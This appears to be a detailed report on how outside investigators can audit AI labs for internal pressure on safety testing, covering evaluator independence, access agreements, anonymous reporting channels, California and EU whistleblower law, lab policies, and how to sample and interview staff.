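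Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. Staff may hesitate to talk to assessors even with permission, because OpenAI has since dismissed METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry. The contact was one of three people, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who signed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

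Evaluators also have to keep some information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells METR staff not to comment on labs based on non-public information. Companies probably wouldn't give METR access without a rule like this. But employees should know before they confide in an evaluator that the evaluator may not be able to repeat what they say.

### The case for auditing management as well as models

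A group of more than 40 researchers has proposed a fuller kind of inspection. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as rigorous checking by outsiders of a company's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. They sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence a reader can place in the result:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
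- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information. They depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take still less on trust. At the top level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

They recommend AAL-1 for all companies near the frontier and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading ones. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now every audit will leave some room for a company to mislead its auditors. METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than anything at OpenAI does, though nobody appears to have formally assigned a level to either company's arrangements.

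Brundage and colleagues include governance because risk comes from how a company's models, hardware and management interact. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. Suppose a lab planned seven tests, a vice-president dropped two to save a week, and the model passed the other five. An auditor who looks only at the model will report five passes, but reading the meeting minutes as well might reveal the two dropped tests.

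They say auditors should have access to evidence including records of governance decisions, records of how computing power was allocated, and interviews with staff. The computing records would help investigators determine whether a safety team waited longer for computing power than the product teams did. They say safety culture changes slowly and needs a thorough periodic review, with extra reviews after a serious incident or a major release.

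An auditor would find it harder to grade a culture than to check whether a test ran, because two competent auditors could hear the same twenty interviews and disagree about how frightened people were. That is a reason for auditors to report specific acts, such as refused requests for more time, and to be careful with overall ratings. Several of the proposal's authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could expect more work if companies adopted it. The paper does ask for disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

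### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence that payment matters comes from industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many plants there had to have private auditors measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years, in partnership with the state regulator. About half the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once:

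- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, which suggests that the problem lay more in the incentives than in the people.

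The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Findings from an inquiry at an AI lab are also harder to check, because nobody can go back and measure past pressure on staff the way an engineer can put a second probe in a chimney. The nearest equivalent would be for a second team to re-interview some of the witnesses and reread some of the files.

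*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found a similar pattern in nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories in 66 countries. These audits are a closer comparison to investigations of AI labs because auditors have to talk to employees. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and when an auditor had inspected the same factory before. All-male teams and less experienced or less trained teams also reported fewer.

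This study was not an experiment, so some of the difference could be real. For instance, a factory may improve between visits, and a returning auditor would then find fewer problems. The researchers controlled for many such differences statistically, but unlike the Gujarat team, they could not assign auditors at random. A related study, *Codes in Context* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet, 2015), found that factories followed labour codes more closely in countries with strict labour laws and a free press, so private audits may work better where others also monitor factories.

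AI labs still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, and they should not, for example, own its shares or take its funding (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*). Transluce is unpaid, but refusing a fee does not make an evaluator independent if it needs access from the lab. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

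METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open in acknowledging that METR's need for good working relationships with companies affected the project. METR offered companies a "silent exit option" and set a relatively high bar for which redactions it would contest. Both concessions may have been necessary to get companies to take part, and neither is anything like falsifying a result. But they suggest that an honest evaluator can go easier on a company it hopes to work with again.

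AI labs could use something like the Gujarat system, with companies paying into a common fund and a regulator or an independent body choosing the evaluator. Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified groups. Embedded evaluators also need time to learn how a lab works, which is a reason not to replace them every year. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the technical team in place and bring in new people for the interviews about management.

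### Terms to settle before starting

Few investigators can choose how they are funded, but most can insist on a written agreement. It should cover at least five things. If the company refuses the second or the fifth, the investigator should be ready to walk away and to say so publicly.

1. Scope. The agreement names the launches, teams, offices and dates that the inquiry will cover, and says explicitly that management decisions are included. The investigator can widen the scope if the evidence leads elsewhere, and can publish a list of requests that the company refused.
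2. Private interviews. The investigator chooses whom to see, from a full staff list. No manager, company lawyer or observer attends, and the company does not ask who spoke or what they said. It also releases staff in writing from any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from answering.
3. Record preservation. The company suspends automatic deletion of messages, calendars and test logs on the day it signs, before it sees the detailed questions. This includes the accounts of people who have left.
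4. Redaction. The contract lists the permitted reasons, such as customer data or security details, and rules out embarrassment as one of them. The report marks every cut and gives the reason for it. Someone who does not answer to management, such as an independent board committee, receives the full text and settles disputes.
5. Publication. The company has a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to correct errors of fact and write a reply. After that the investigator publishes without needing approval, even if the company has ended the inquiry early.

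## Receiving and testing anonymous reports

Once the company has agreed terms, the investigator needs a way for staff to get in touch without their managers finding out. An unsigned letter hides its writer well enough, but the investigator can't reply to ask which test the writer means or which week it happened. Modern hotlines solve this with a numbered mailbox, through which the investigator can question someone without learning their name.

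### From submission to closure

In a hypothetical case, a tester wants to report that her manager dropped a round of biological-weapons tests to keep a launch date. She opens the reporting site on her own phone, away from the office network. The site is run by an outside firm, lets her report without logging in, and keeps no record of her internet address. After she submits her account, she receives a case number and a password, which she can use to return and answer the investigator's questions. If she loses the password, the investigator can no longer contact her, so the site should tell her to keep it somewhere other than her work laptop.

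An intake officer reads the report first and separates the account of what happened from anything that shows who wrote it. Identifying phrases, such as "as the only virologist on the team", go into a sealed file that only the officer can open, as does the name of anyone who reports confidentially. The investigator gets a summary in the officer's words, under the case number. This removes some information the investigator needs, such as whether the author was in a position to see what she describes. The officer can pass that on in general terms, such as "the author worked on these tests".

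Before sending the summary to anyone, the officer checks for conflicts of interest. Whoever handles the case should not work under anyone named in the report and should have had no part in the launch decision. At an AI lab this may exclude much of the legal department, because lawyers often advise on launches. If the report names the chief executive, every employee has a conflict, and the case should go to independent directors or an outside firm. The officer repeats the check whenever a new name comes up.

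The investigator writes back within a day or two to confirm that the report has arrived and to ask the first questions. Because an anonymous source's job title and track record are unknown, the investigator has to test what she wrote. One way is to ask about something harmless that only a person close to the work would know, such as which tool the testers were using that month. A right answer suggests that she was there, but it isn't evidence that the manager did anything wrong. Three anonymous reports may also come from one person, and if all three contain the same mistake, the investigator should probably count them as one source.

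The investigator updates the tester regularly during the inquiry, even when there is little to tell her. Before closing the case, the investigator gives her the provisional result and asks her what is missing. She may know, for example, that the log the investigator relied on covers only automated tests. The final entry should record whether the evidence refuted the claim or could not settle it. Many hotlines file both outcomes as "unsubstantiated", which makes a reporter with no documents look like one who was wrong. A month or so later, the investigator asks her whether anyone has treated her worse since.

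### How sources get exposed

Even if a mailbox hides the tester's name, the facts in her report can identify her. Suppose the lab has 1,000 employees and her report contains three facts, each known to one employee in ten. If knowing one fact is unrelated to knowing the others, the expected number of people who know all three is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one. In practice, people who know the test plan also go to the same meetings, so the true number is probably higher. But a company with an organisation chart and access to staff calendars can work out who they are in an afternoon.

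Writing style can also identify a reporter. Narayanan and colleagues (2012), in *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification*, trained software on the writing of 100,000 bloggers, and it correctly identified the author of unsigned samples more than 20% of the time. An employer has a much easier task, with perhaps a dozen suspects and years of messages from each. This is the main reason the intake officer should paraphrase. A reporter can also have a language model rewrite her text to disguise her style, but she should not use her employer's model, which may log the request.

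Logs can expose a source who has written nothing. In 2017 the news site The Intercept showed US officials a leaked intelligence document to check that it was genuine. According to the FBI's affidavit, creases suggested that someone had printed it. Six people had printed it, and one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the outlet from her work computer. Investigators are supposed to verify a document with the organisation it came from, as the journalists did. An inquiry at a lab should assume that the company can see who opened a file and may check. OpenAI reportedly used ChatGPT to trace a leak partly in this way, and the search of staff phones there gives employees another reason for caution.

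### Asking for detail without identifying the source

The investigator needs some of the same details that would expose the tester. Much depends on how they phrase the questions.

| Risky question | Safer question |
|---|---|
| What is your job? | Did you see this yourself, hear it from someone who was there, or work it out? |
| Who was at the meeting? | Did fewer than five people hear this, five to twenty, or more? |
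| What day was it? | Was it before or after the company announced the launch date? |
| What were the manager's exact words? | What did you understand that you had to do, or stop doing? |
| Can you send the email? | What kind of record would show this, and how many people can open it? |

An investigator should ask an anonymous source early on whether she has already objected openly. If she argued with her manager in a meeting, he will suspect her no matter which details the investigator leaves out, and she should know that before she goes further.

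The investigator keeps estimating how many people could know everything the source has said so far. As a rule of thumb, they might decide that no detail leaves the sealed file unless at least ten people could have supplied it. A safety team of three can never meet that threshold. In that case, the investigator can look for the same fact independently of her report, for instance by asking for records of every cancelled test across several launches. They can also explain the risk to her and let her decide whether to take it. If she refuses and the wider search finds nothing, a true claim may go unproved.

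### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires "large frontier developers" to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. These are companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI as one in January 2026. Anthropic and xAI very probably qualify by now, given the size of their recent models and the revenue of xAI's parent company.

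Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, such a company must:

- let covered employees report anonymously, if they believe in good faith that they have something reportable;
- update the person who reported every month on the investigation and on what the company has done;
- share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses;
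- give covered employees clear notice of their rights, for example by a permanent notice at work or a written one each year.

Covered employees are those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks this definition probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, but a court could read it as covering only the few who handle catastrophic risks. Contractors are generally not covered, although labs often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses.

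For a claim of internal pressure, the limits on subject matter are a bigger obstacle. The channel only has to accept reports of a breach of the Act's transparency rules or of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A complaint that a manager bullies testers into finishing early is neither. But the Act also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A tester can therefore report a violation if the developer promised a second round of tests in its framework and the manager cancelled it, but she may have nothing to report if the developer promised only "appropriate testing".

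The protection is incomplete even when the subject qualifies. An employee can use the channel in good faith, but the Act protects her from retaliation only if she also had "reasonable cause" for her belief, which is a higher standard. The Act does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify her. The institute adds that if a company opens the channel only to covered employees, it would have fewer people to search through. And since the Act requires only a "reasonable" process, in-house lawyers could run it, though their duty is to the company.

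### What the EU offers

Staff who don't trust an internal channel can go to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act on general-purpose models, which opened a reporting site in late November 2025. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the site is for people professionally connected to an AI provider, including contractors and shareholders, so it covers some people whom California leaves out. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where reporters can follow progress and answer questions without giving a name. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The choice of form matters because the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which is open to the general public, requires a name and contact details.

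When the site opened, the law did not protect its users from their employers. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission as saying then that reports about the AI Act would come under the EU's Whistleblower Directive from 2 August 2026. The directive bans retaliation against people who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported, and it makes the employer prove that a later punishment had another cause. Recipients normally have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, whereas California's updates are monthly. Each member state decides whether its authorities and companies must accept anonymous reports, but an anonymous reporter whose name comes out later has the same protection as any other reporter.

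The site takes reports of breaches of the AI Act, so a source has to connect the pressure to something the Act requires. A researcher in San Francisco could report a European breach through the site, but I doubt the directive would help her much if her employer dismissed her in California. A colleague in the Dublin office would be much better protected.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published

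OpenAI has published the fullest policy of the three. Employees, contractors and others who work for OpenAI can report through its Integrity Line, which its Compliance team manages (OpenAI, 2026). The line supports anonymous two-way contact, and OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify a reporter. The policy calls for a check for conflicts of interest before anyone takes a case, an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. For some kinds of complaint, including retaliation, OpenAI may also check in with the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

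These steps apply to reports of misconduct, but "AI Safety Concerns" follow a different procedure. Compliance works with experts to review whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and it can pass the concern to senior leadership or to the board's safety committee. The policy states that this review is not a formal investigation, and it promises anonymous reporters only that they will be told when it is over.

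Compliance at OpenAI could treat a claim of internal pressure as either a safety concern or misconduct. The policy lists "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes" as a safety concern, but an intentional violation of a safety policy counts as misconduct. If Compliance treats the dropped tests as a safety concern, it may conclude that the launch was a business decision involving the appropriate people and take no further action. If it treats them as misconduct, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. An OpenAI employee filing a report would therefore do well to name the rule she thinks her manager deliberately broke. Even then, the investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome, which is awkward when the complaint is about management.

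AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It also found that the policy does not commit OpenAI to several things California requires, including continuing monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors and a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. The policy does not offer an appeal either. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of these things in practice, and notes that the policy lets anyone use the anonymous line, while California only requires companies to open one to covered employees.

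Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. AIWI reports that staff can file anonymously through software from the hotline company NAVEX, and that research partners and outside evaluators seem to be able to use it too. Anthropic handles other misconduct and breaches of law under policies that were not public when AIWI wrote. A complaint about a manager who wears down a safety team without breaking the scaling policy would fall under one of those policies, so outsiders can't tell what would happen to it. If Anthropic drops a commitment from the scaling policy, people can no longer use this channel to report breaches of that commitment. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* mentions two other routes for staff, an emergency alert system and a forum for general concerns, but describes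 only the scaling-policy channel as anonymous.

xAI has published much less. xAI (2026), its safety framework of June 2026, names "employee escalation" as one way the company might learn of a serious incident. It also says that monitoring of released models "may include" anonymous reporting channels, without saying whether staff could use them. It gives no timetable for replies and no rule against retaliation. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said that it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private because it "only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason, since the same could be said of most such policies, including those that other companies publish. The silence doesn't show that xAI is breaking California law, which requires a channel and notice to staff but does not require the company to publish its policy.

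At the start of 2026, AIWI reported that neither Google DeepMind nor Meta had published a whistleblowing policy. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. It also reports that an unnamed AI company responded to AIWI's campaign for published policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

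### How much hotline reports are worth

Figures from other industries suggest that investigators should take anonymous reports seriously, because many turn out to be true. NAVEX, which publishes yearly statistics from its customers' hotlines, reported that in 2024 the typical customer substantiated 46% of the cases it closed. Customers regularly substantiate a larger share of named reports (about half in recent years) than of anonymous ones (a little over a third). Some of that gap may come from people who use anonymity to settle scores, but some must come from investigators who could not get their questions answered.

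Tips also uncover things that formal checks miss. *Occupational Fraud 2024*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 1,921 cases of fraud by employees and managers. Tips exposed 43% of them, more than three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. About half of the tips came from employees.

A busy hotline may be a good sign. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed US companies, all NAVEX customers. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, which is a typical difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may simply attract both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Still, it is evidence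 against the common assumption that a rise in reports means conduct is getting worse.

There are good reasons to doubt that these numbers apply to reports of safety pressure at AI labs. Most hotline reports concern personnel matters such as harassment or unfair treatment, and the examiners' cases are all fraud. Managers usually want to know if an employee is stealing from the company, but a manager who shortens a test may be doing what his superiors want. The people who decide whether to substantiate the complaint may work for those same superiors. Fraud also has a legal definition and leaves a trail of payments, but two honest investigators could disagree about whether a tight deadline was improper. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of harm here, because a dropped test that leads to no accident will seldom end in court.

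I would apply to AI labs the general lesson that anonymous reports are often true, but not the percentages. No comparable figures exist for AI labs. AIWI's *AI Companies* rated six labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and found that none published results from its own reporting system.

### When nobody reports

A year without hotline reports of pressure to put safety second doesn't prove that a lab's staff face none, though the company may say it does. Staff may not know the hotline exists, may not trust it, or may raise everything in ordinary meetings, as OpenAI's policy encourages them to do with safety concerns. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out steps for complying with the AI Act, lists active use of internal channels among the signs of a healthy attitude to risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed its safety chapter, according to METR (2026), so they can't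 easily present an unused channel as good news.

Some employees stay silent at work because they were advised to. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern internally, and it quotes the National Whistleblower Center's advice to generally avoid internal channels. It also cites research finding that people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most people try their employer first, as all six named insiders AIWI studied did, so people who reported internally would make up most of the retaliation cases even if doing so were no riskier than going outside.

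The easiest way to tell these explanations apart is an awareness check, in which the investigator asks randomly chosen employees how they would report a manager anonymously and who would read the report. If most of them can't answer, the absence of reports means very little. If they know the channel but say they would never use it, the problem is trust, and a survey that hides individual answers can show how widespread the distrust is.

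With the agreement of one or two independent directors, an investigator can test the reporting system by filing an invented complaint. The investigator records how long the reply takes, whether the follow-up questions are safe for an anonymous reporter to answer, who handles the complaint, and whether anyone tries to identify who wrote it. One version should accuse a senior executive, to test the conflict check. The complaint must not accuse a real person of anything that could damage them if it leaked, and the directors should reveal the test before anyone acts on the complaint.

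The last check is to compare offices, allowing for the fact that small ones will often have no reports by chance. NAVEX's typical customer receives about 1.6 reports a year per 100 employees, on all subjects. At that rate, an office of 60 people would average about one report a year and have none in nearly four years out of ten. An office of 400 would average six or seven, and the chance of it having none in a year is well under 1%. But if only one report in 20 concerned safety, the office of 400 would have no safety reports in about 73% of years.

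The investigator should compare reports on all subjects before looking at safety reports alone. If an office of 400 sends in complaints about pay and harassment but none about safety, its staff evidently know the hotline and trust it for some purposes. They may have no safety complaints, or they may think safety is the one subject on which the company won't listen. If the office sends in no reports at all while a similar office sends in the usual number, the more likely explanation is that staff are afraid of the hotline or have never heard of it, and interviews should start at that office.

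## Interviewing staff across offices

Interviews reach staff who don't use a hotline, such as a tester who saw a colleague's test cancelled in a meeting and told nobody, or an engineer who attended the same meeting and remembers nothing improper. How reliable their answers are depends partly on who chose them and what anyone told them beforehand.

### Building the sample

The investigator first asks for a complete list of staff to use as the sampling frame. Payroll is a better start than the company directory, which may omit people on leave, but payroll will miss contractors paid by an agency. The investigator can compare the total with the number of active accounts on the company's messaging system. If payroll has 800 names and the messaging system has 870 accounts, the company should explain the extra 70.

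The interviewees come from four groups:

- Everyone in the team that the claim names. If the investigator sees only some of them, colleagues will wonder why, and the source may be among those left out.
- A random sample of everyone else, drawn separately by office, function and seniority. Safety researchers, product managers and executives see different parts of a launch.
- People who left in the past two years. They no longer have a job there to lose, though some still own shares in the company and others left angry.
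- Contractors. A lab that is unhappy with one can simply not renew the contract.

The investigator should use software to make the random draw and keep the settings so that someone else can repeat it. The investigator should also record refusals and give the number for each office in the published report. If 25 of 80 people decline, the investigator shouldn't quietly replace them with more willing colleagues, because the people who decline may be the most frightened.

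### How many interviews are enough

Suppose a share *p* of staff know about a cancelled test. If investigators interview *n* randomly chosen people, the chance that none of them know is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of reaching at least one person who knows is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% of staff know, 59 interviews give a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them.

Some people who know will keep quiet. If only half of those who know would tell an interviewer, the share of staff who know and would say so drops to 2.5%, and the investigator needs about 119 interviews for the same chance of hearing from at least one of them.

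| Share of staff who know and would say so | Random interviews for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2.5% | 119 |
| 1% | 299 |

These figures are for large companies. A small company needs slightly fewer interviews because each one covers a larger share of the staff. In a company of 200, 51 interviews would be enough instead of 59.

If none of 59 randomly chosen staff members reports the event, the investigator can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of staff know about it and would admit it. But if only six people in a company of 800 know, 59 random interviews have a better than 60% chance of missing all of them. This is the main reason to interview everyone on the named team, whatever the random sample shows.

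Small offices cause a similar problem. Suppose the event happened in an office with 40 of the company's 800 staff, and nobody elsewhere heard about it. A proportional sample of 60 people will include about three from that office. If ten of the 40 know about the event, three interviews have about a 59% chance of reaching at least one of them, and ten have about a 96% chance. If half of those ten would stay silent, the investigator needs 18 interviews for the same 96% chance of reaching someone who will talk. At that point it may be simpler to interview all 40, which also makes it harder for a manager to guess who talked.

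The investigator has to correct for this oversampling before generalizing to the whole company. Suppose they interview 20 people in the small office and 57 elsewhere, and ten people, all in the small office, describe the event. That is 13% of the interviewees. But those ten are half of the people interviewed in the small office, and half of its 40 staff is 20 people, so the best estimate for the whole company is 2.5%.

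### When the company chooses, or staff volunteer

This arithmetic works only if the selection is random. If the company supplies a list of 100 "suitable" people and only one of them knows about the event, 59 interviews have a 59% chance of reaching that person. If the list leaves out everyone who knows, no number of interviews will help. This may happen even if the company isn't trying to hide anything, because an HR manager asked to suggest people who "know the launch process" will naturally think of confident, articulate staff who get on well with their managers.

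A group of volunteers can include too many people who know about an event, or too few. Suppose 40 of 800 staff know about it. If half of them volunteer, along with 5% of everybody else, the investigator gets 20 people who know and 38 who don't. About a third of the volunteers would then describe the event, although only one employee in 20 knows about it. But if the people who know are too frightened to come forward, the volunteers may include none of them.

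An investigator should still talk to staff who volunteer, since they are often the quickest way to find out about an event. But their accounts can't show how common something is, so the investigator should count them separately from the random sample.

### Conducting the interview

The steps below suit an interview of about an hour.

1. The investigator arranges a private place away from the office, or a video call on the employee's own device. The invitation goes to a personal address, because colleagues can often see a company calendar. Every interview takes the same amount of time, so that a long one doesn't mark somebody out as a source.
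2. Two interviewers attend, one to ask questions and one to take notes. The employee may bring a lawyer of their own, a friend or, where there is a union, a representative. Any interpreter comes from outside the company. The access agreement should already have excluded managers, company lawyers and observers.
3. Before asking anything, the interviewer explains what will happen to the answers and who will see them.
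4. The employee gives a free account in response to an open request, such as "Tell me about the weeks before the launch, starting wherever you like". The interviewer does not interrupt.
5. The interviewer goes back over particular events, separating what the employee saw, heard and inferred.
6. Only then does the interviewer bring out documents. They also ask what other records should exist and who else was there.
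7. The note-taker reads back the main points, and the employee corrects them. The interviewer gives the employee a private way to add something later or to report retaliation.

The promise of confidentiality needs careful wording. An investigator can promise not to tell the company who said what, to store names apart from the notes, and to show employees any quotation before publishing it. They can't promise that colleagues won't guess who spoke, or that a court will never order them to hand over the notes. In the EU, managers can also ask the investigator's organisation for the personal data it holds on them, which may include what staff said about them. The law allows the organisation to withhold material that would harm other people's rights, but an interviewer should still mention the risk.

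Leading questions can change what people remember as well as what they say. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. Students gave an average of about 41 miles per hour when the question said the cars "smashed" into each other, and 34 when it said "hit". "How badly did they rush the tests?" is also a leading question, because it assumes the tests were rushed. An interviewer could better ask, "How long did the tests take, and how long had you planned for?"

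An internal survey at Anthropic shows how question wording and follow-up can both push answers in one direction. The survey concerned a model's abilities rather than pressure on staff, but the same problems can arise in interviews. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The key question was in a table labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

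Five employees gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic messaged them to ask what they meant. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that the messages put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of them. But METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. An interviewer who wants to check surprising answers should also ask the same follow-up questions of people who gave expected answers.

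### What helps people remember

The best-tested method for improving recall is the cognitive interview, which the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed for police in the 1980s. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the place and recall how they felt, to report everything, even details that seem trivial, and to go through events again in a different order. The witness does most of the talking. *Field Test of the Cognitive Interview* (Fisher, Geiselman and Amador, 1989) found that detectives in Miami collected 47% more information from real victims and witnesses after training in the method than before.

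*The Cognitive Interview* (Köhnken, Milne, Memon and Bull, 1999) pooled 42 studies and found that witnesses recalled many more correct details in cognitive interviews than in standard ones, along with a few more incorrect ones. Overall accuracy was similar, at 85% for cognitive interviews and 82% for standard ones.

At an AI lab, the interviewer might ask a tester where she was sitting when she heard that the schedule had changed, what she was working on and what she did next. It is best to leave out one of the original techniques, asking what someone else in the room would have seen, because it invites her to guess what her manager was thinking.

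The method probably helps less at a lab than in these studies. Many studies tested people soon after a short film or staged event, whereas a tester may have to recall a meeting from eight months ago. Claims of pressure also tend to depend on what somebody said, and people are poor at remembering exact words. In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared the Watergate testimony of President Nixon's former lawyer with recordings of the same conversations. Dean got many details wrong, including who said what, but he was right that Nixon knew about the cover-up. An interviewer should therefore treat a quotation from memory as evidence of what the speaker meant, unless somebody wrote it down at the time.

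No interviewing technique will help much if the employee remembers perfectly well and is afraid to speak.

### Lawyers, coaching and group sessions

Companies often brief staff before an outside inquiry. A briefing can be harmless or even useful, for example when it tells people that they may bring a lawyer. But lawyers also commonly advise witnesses to answer only the question asked and not to speculate. This advice is sensible under cross-examination, but in an interview that relies on employees describing events in their own words, it can lead them to leave out details the investigator needs, even if everything they say is true.

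The investigator should ask the company in advance for any briefing material, and ask each employee, "Who has spoken to you about this interview, and what did they say?" The investigator can also look out for repeated phrases. If seven people from different teams all describe a launch as "fast but rigorous", they may have heard that in the same briefing. It could also be a company slogan, so the investigator should then ask what "rigorous" meant on that launch.

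A company lawyer who sits in on the interview has a stronger effect, because an employee who wants to criticise a senior manager must do so in front of someone who may advise that manager the next day. An investigator who has to accept this should say so in the published report and give little weight to the absence of complaints.

Group sessions save time, but people can absorb one another's memories. In *Memory Conformity*, Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) showed the two people in each pair different films of the same event, so that each saw some details the other did not. Of those who discussed the event with their partner, 71% later reported at least one detail they could only have learned in the discussion. At a lab, the group may also include someone who decides on promotions. Investigators can use group sessions to learn how a launch normally works, but they should ask who cancelled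 a test in private interviews, held close together so that colleagues have little time to compare accounts.

### Reading differences between offices

Suppose testers in London often describe pressure and those in San Francisco seldom do. A worse manager in London is one of several possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | What the investigator would expect to find | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
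| A local manager is pressing staff | Complaints come mainly from people under that manager, whatever their job | Compare them with teams in the same office that have a different manager |
| The office does different work | People with the same job complain in both offices | Compare testers with testers |
| Staff have shared a rumour by chat | Many people tell the story but few saw anything, and they repeat the same mistakes | Ask each person when and how they first heard it |
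| Something changed in translation | The gap shrinks when people describe events in detail | Have a second translator work from the original without seeing the first version |
| Labour law makes it safer to speak | Staff in one office describe a shared event more frankly | Ask both offices about the same meeting |

Rumours can make a weak claim look well corroborated. If 12 people in one office say that an executive overruled the safety team, but all 12 learned it from the same message thread, the investigator has only one source. The investigator should next interview the person who posted the message.

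Translation can make the word "safety" ambiguous. The German *Sicherheit* means both safety and security, so an engineer in Zurich who complains about skipped *Sicherheitstests* could mean tests for dangerous abilities or tests of the company's defences against hackers. An interviewer can avoid most of this confusion by asking which tests were skipped and what they were supposed to find.

Employment law affects how much staff risk by complaining. Most employers in California can dismiss someone without giving a reason, whereas an employer in France needs a real and serious cause. Some staff in the US also depend on their employer for a visa. Those on an H-1B who lose their job normally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. The same pressure could therefore lead to more complaints in Paris than in San Francisco.

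The gap may also be due to chance. Suppose four of ten people interviewed in one office describe pressure, and one of ten in another. If the two offices were the same, random variation would still produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. With 40 interviews in each office and the same proportions, the chance falls below 1%. Few inquiries can manage that many interviews in every office. An investigator with ten per office can still report what people described, but should be wary of ranking the offices.

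### The expert panel on Boeing

Aviation offers a large published example of interviewing across sites. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. It asked the review panel, among other things, how well the company had instilled "a commitment to safety above all other priorities" in staff who do certain work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The panel's findings appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

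The panel held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees over 11 weeks, each lasting at least an hour. It interviewed Boeing staff, from production workers to senior executives and a member of the board, at six company sites or by video. It also read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and the results of seven surveys by the company and two unions.

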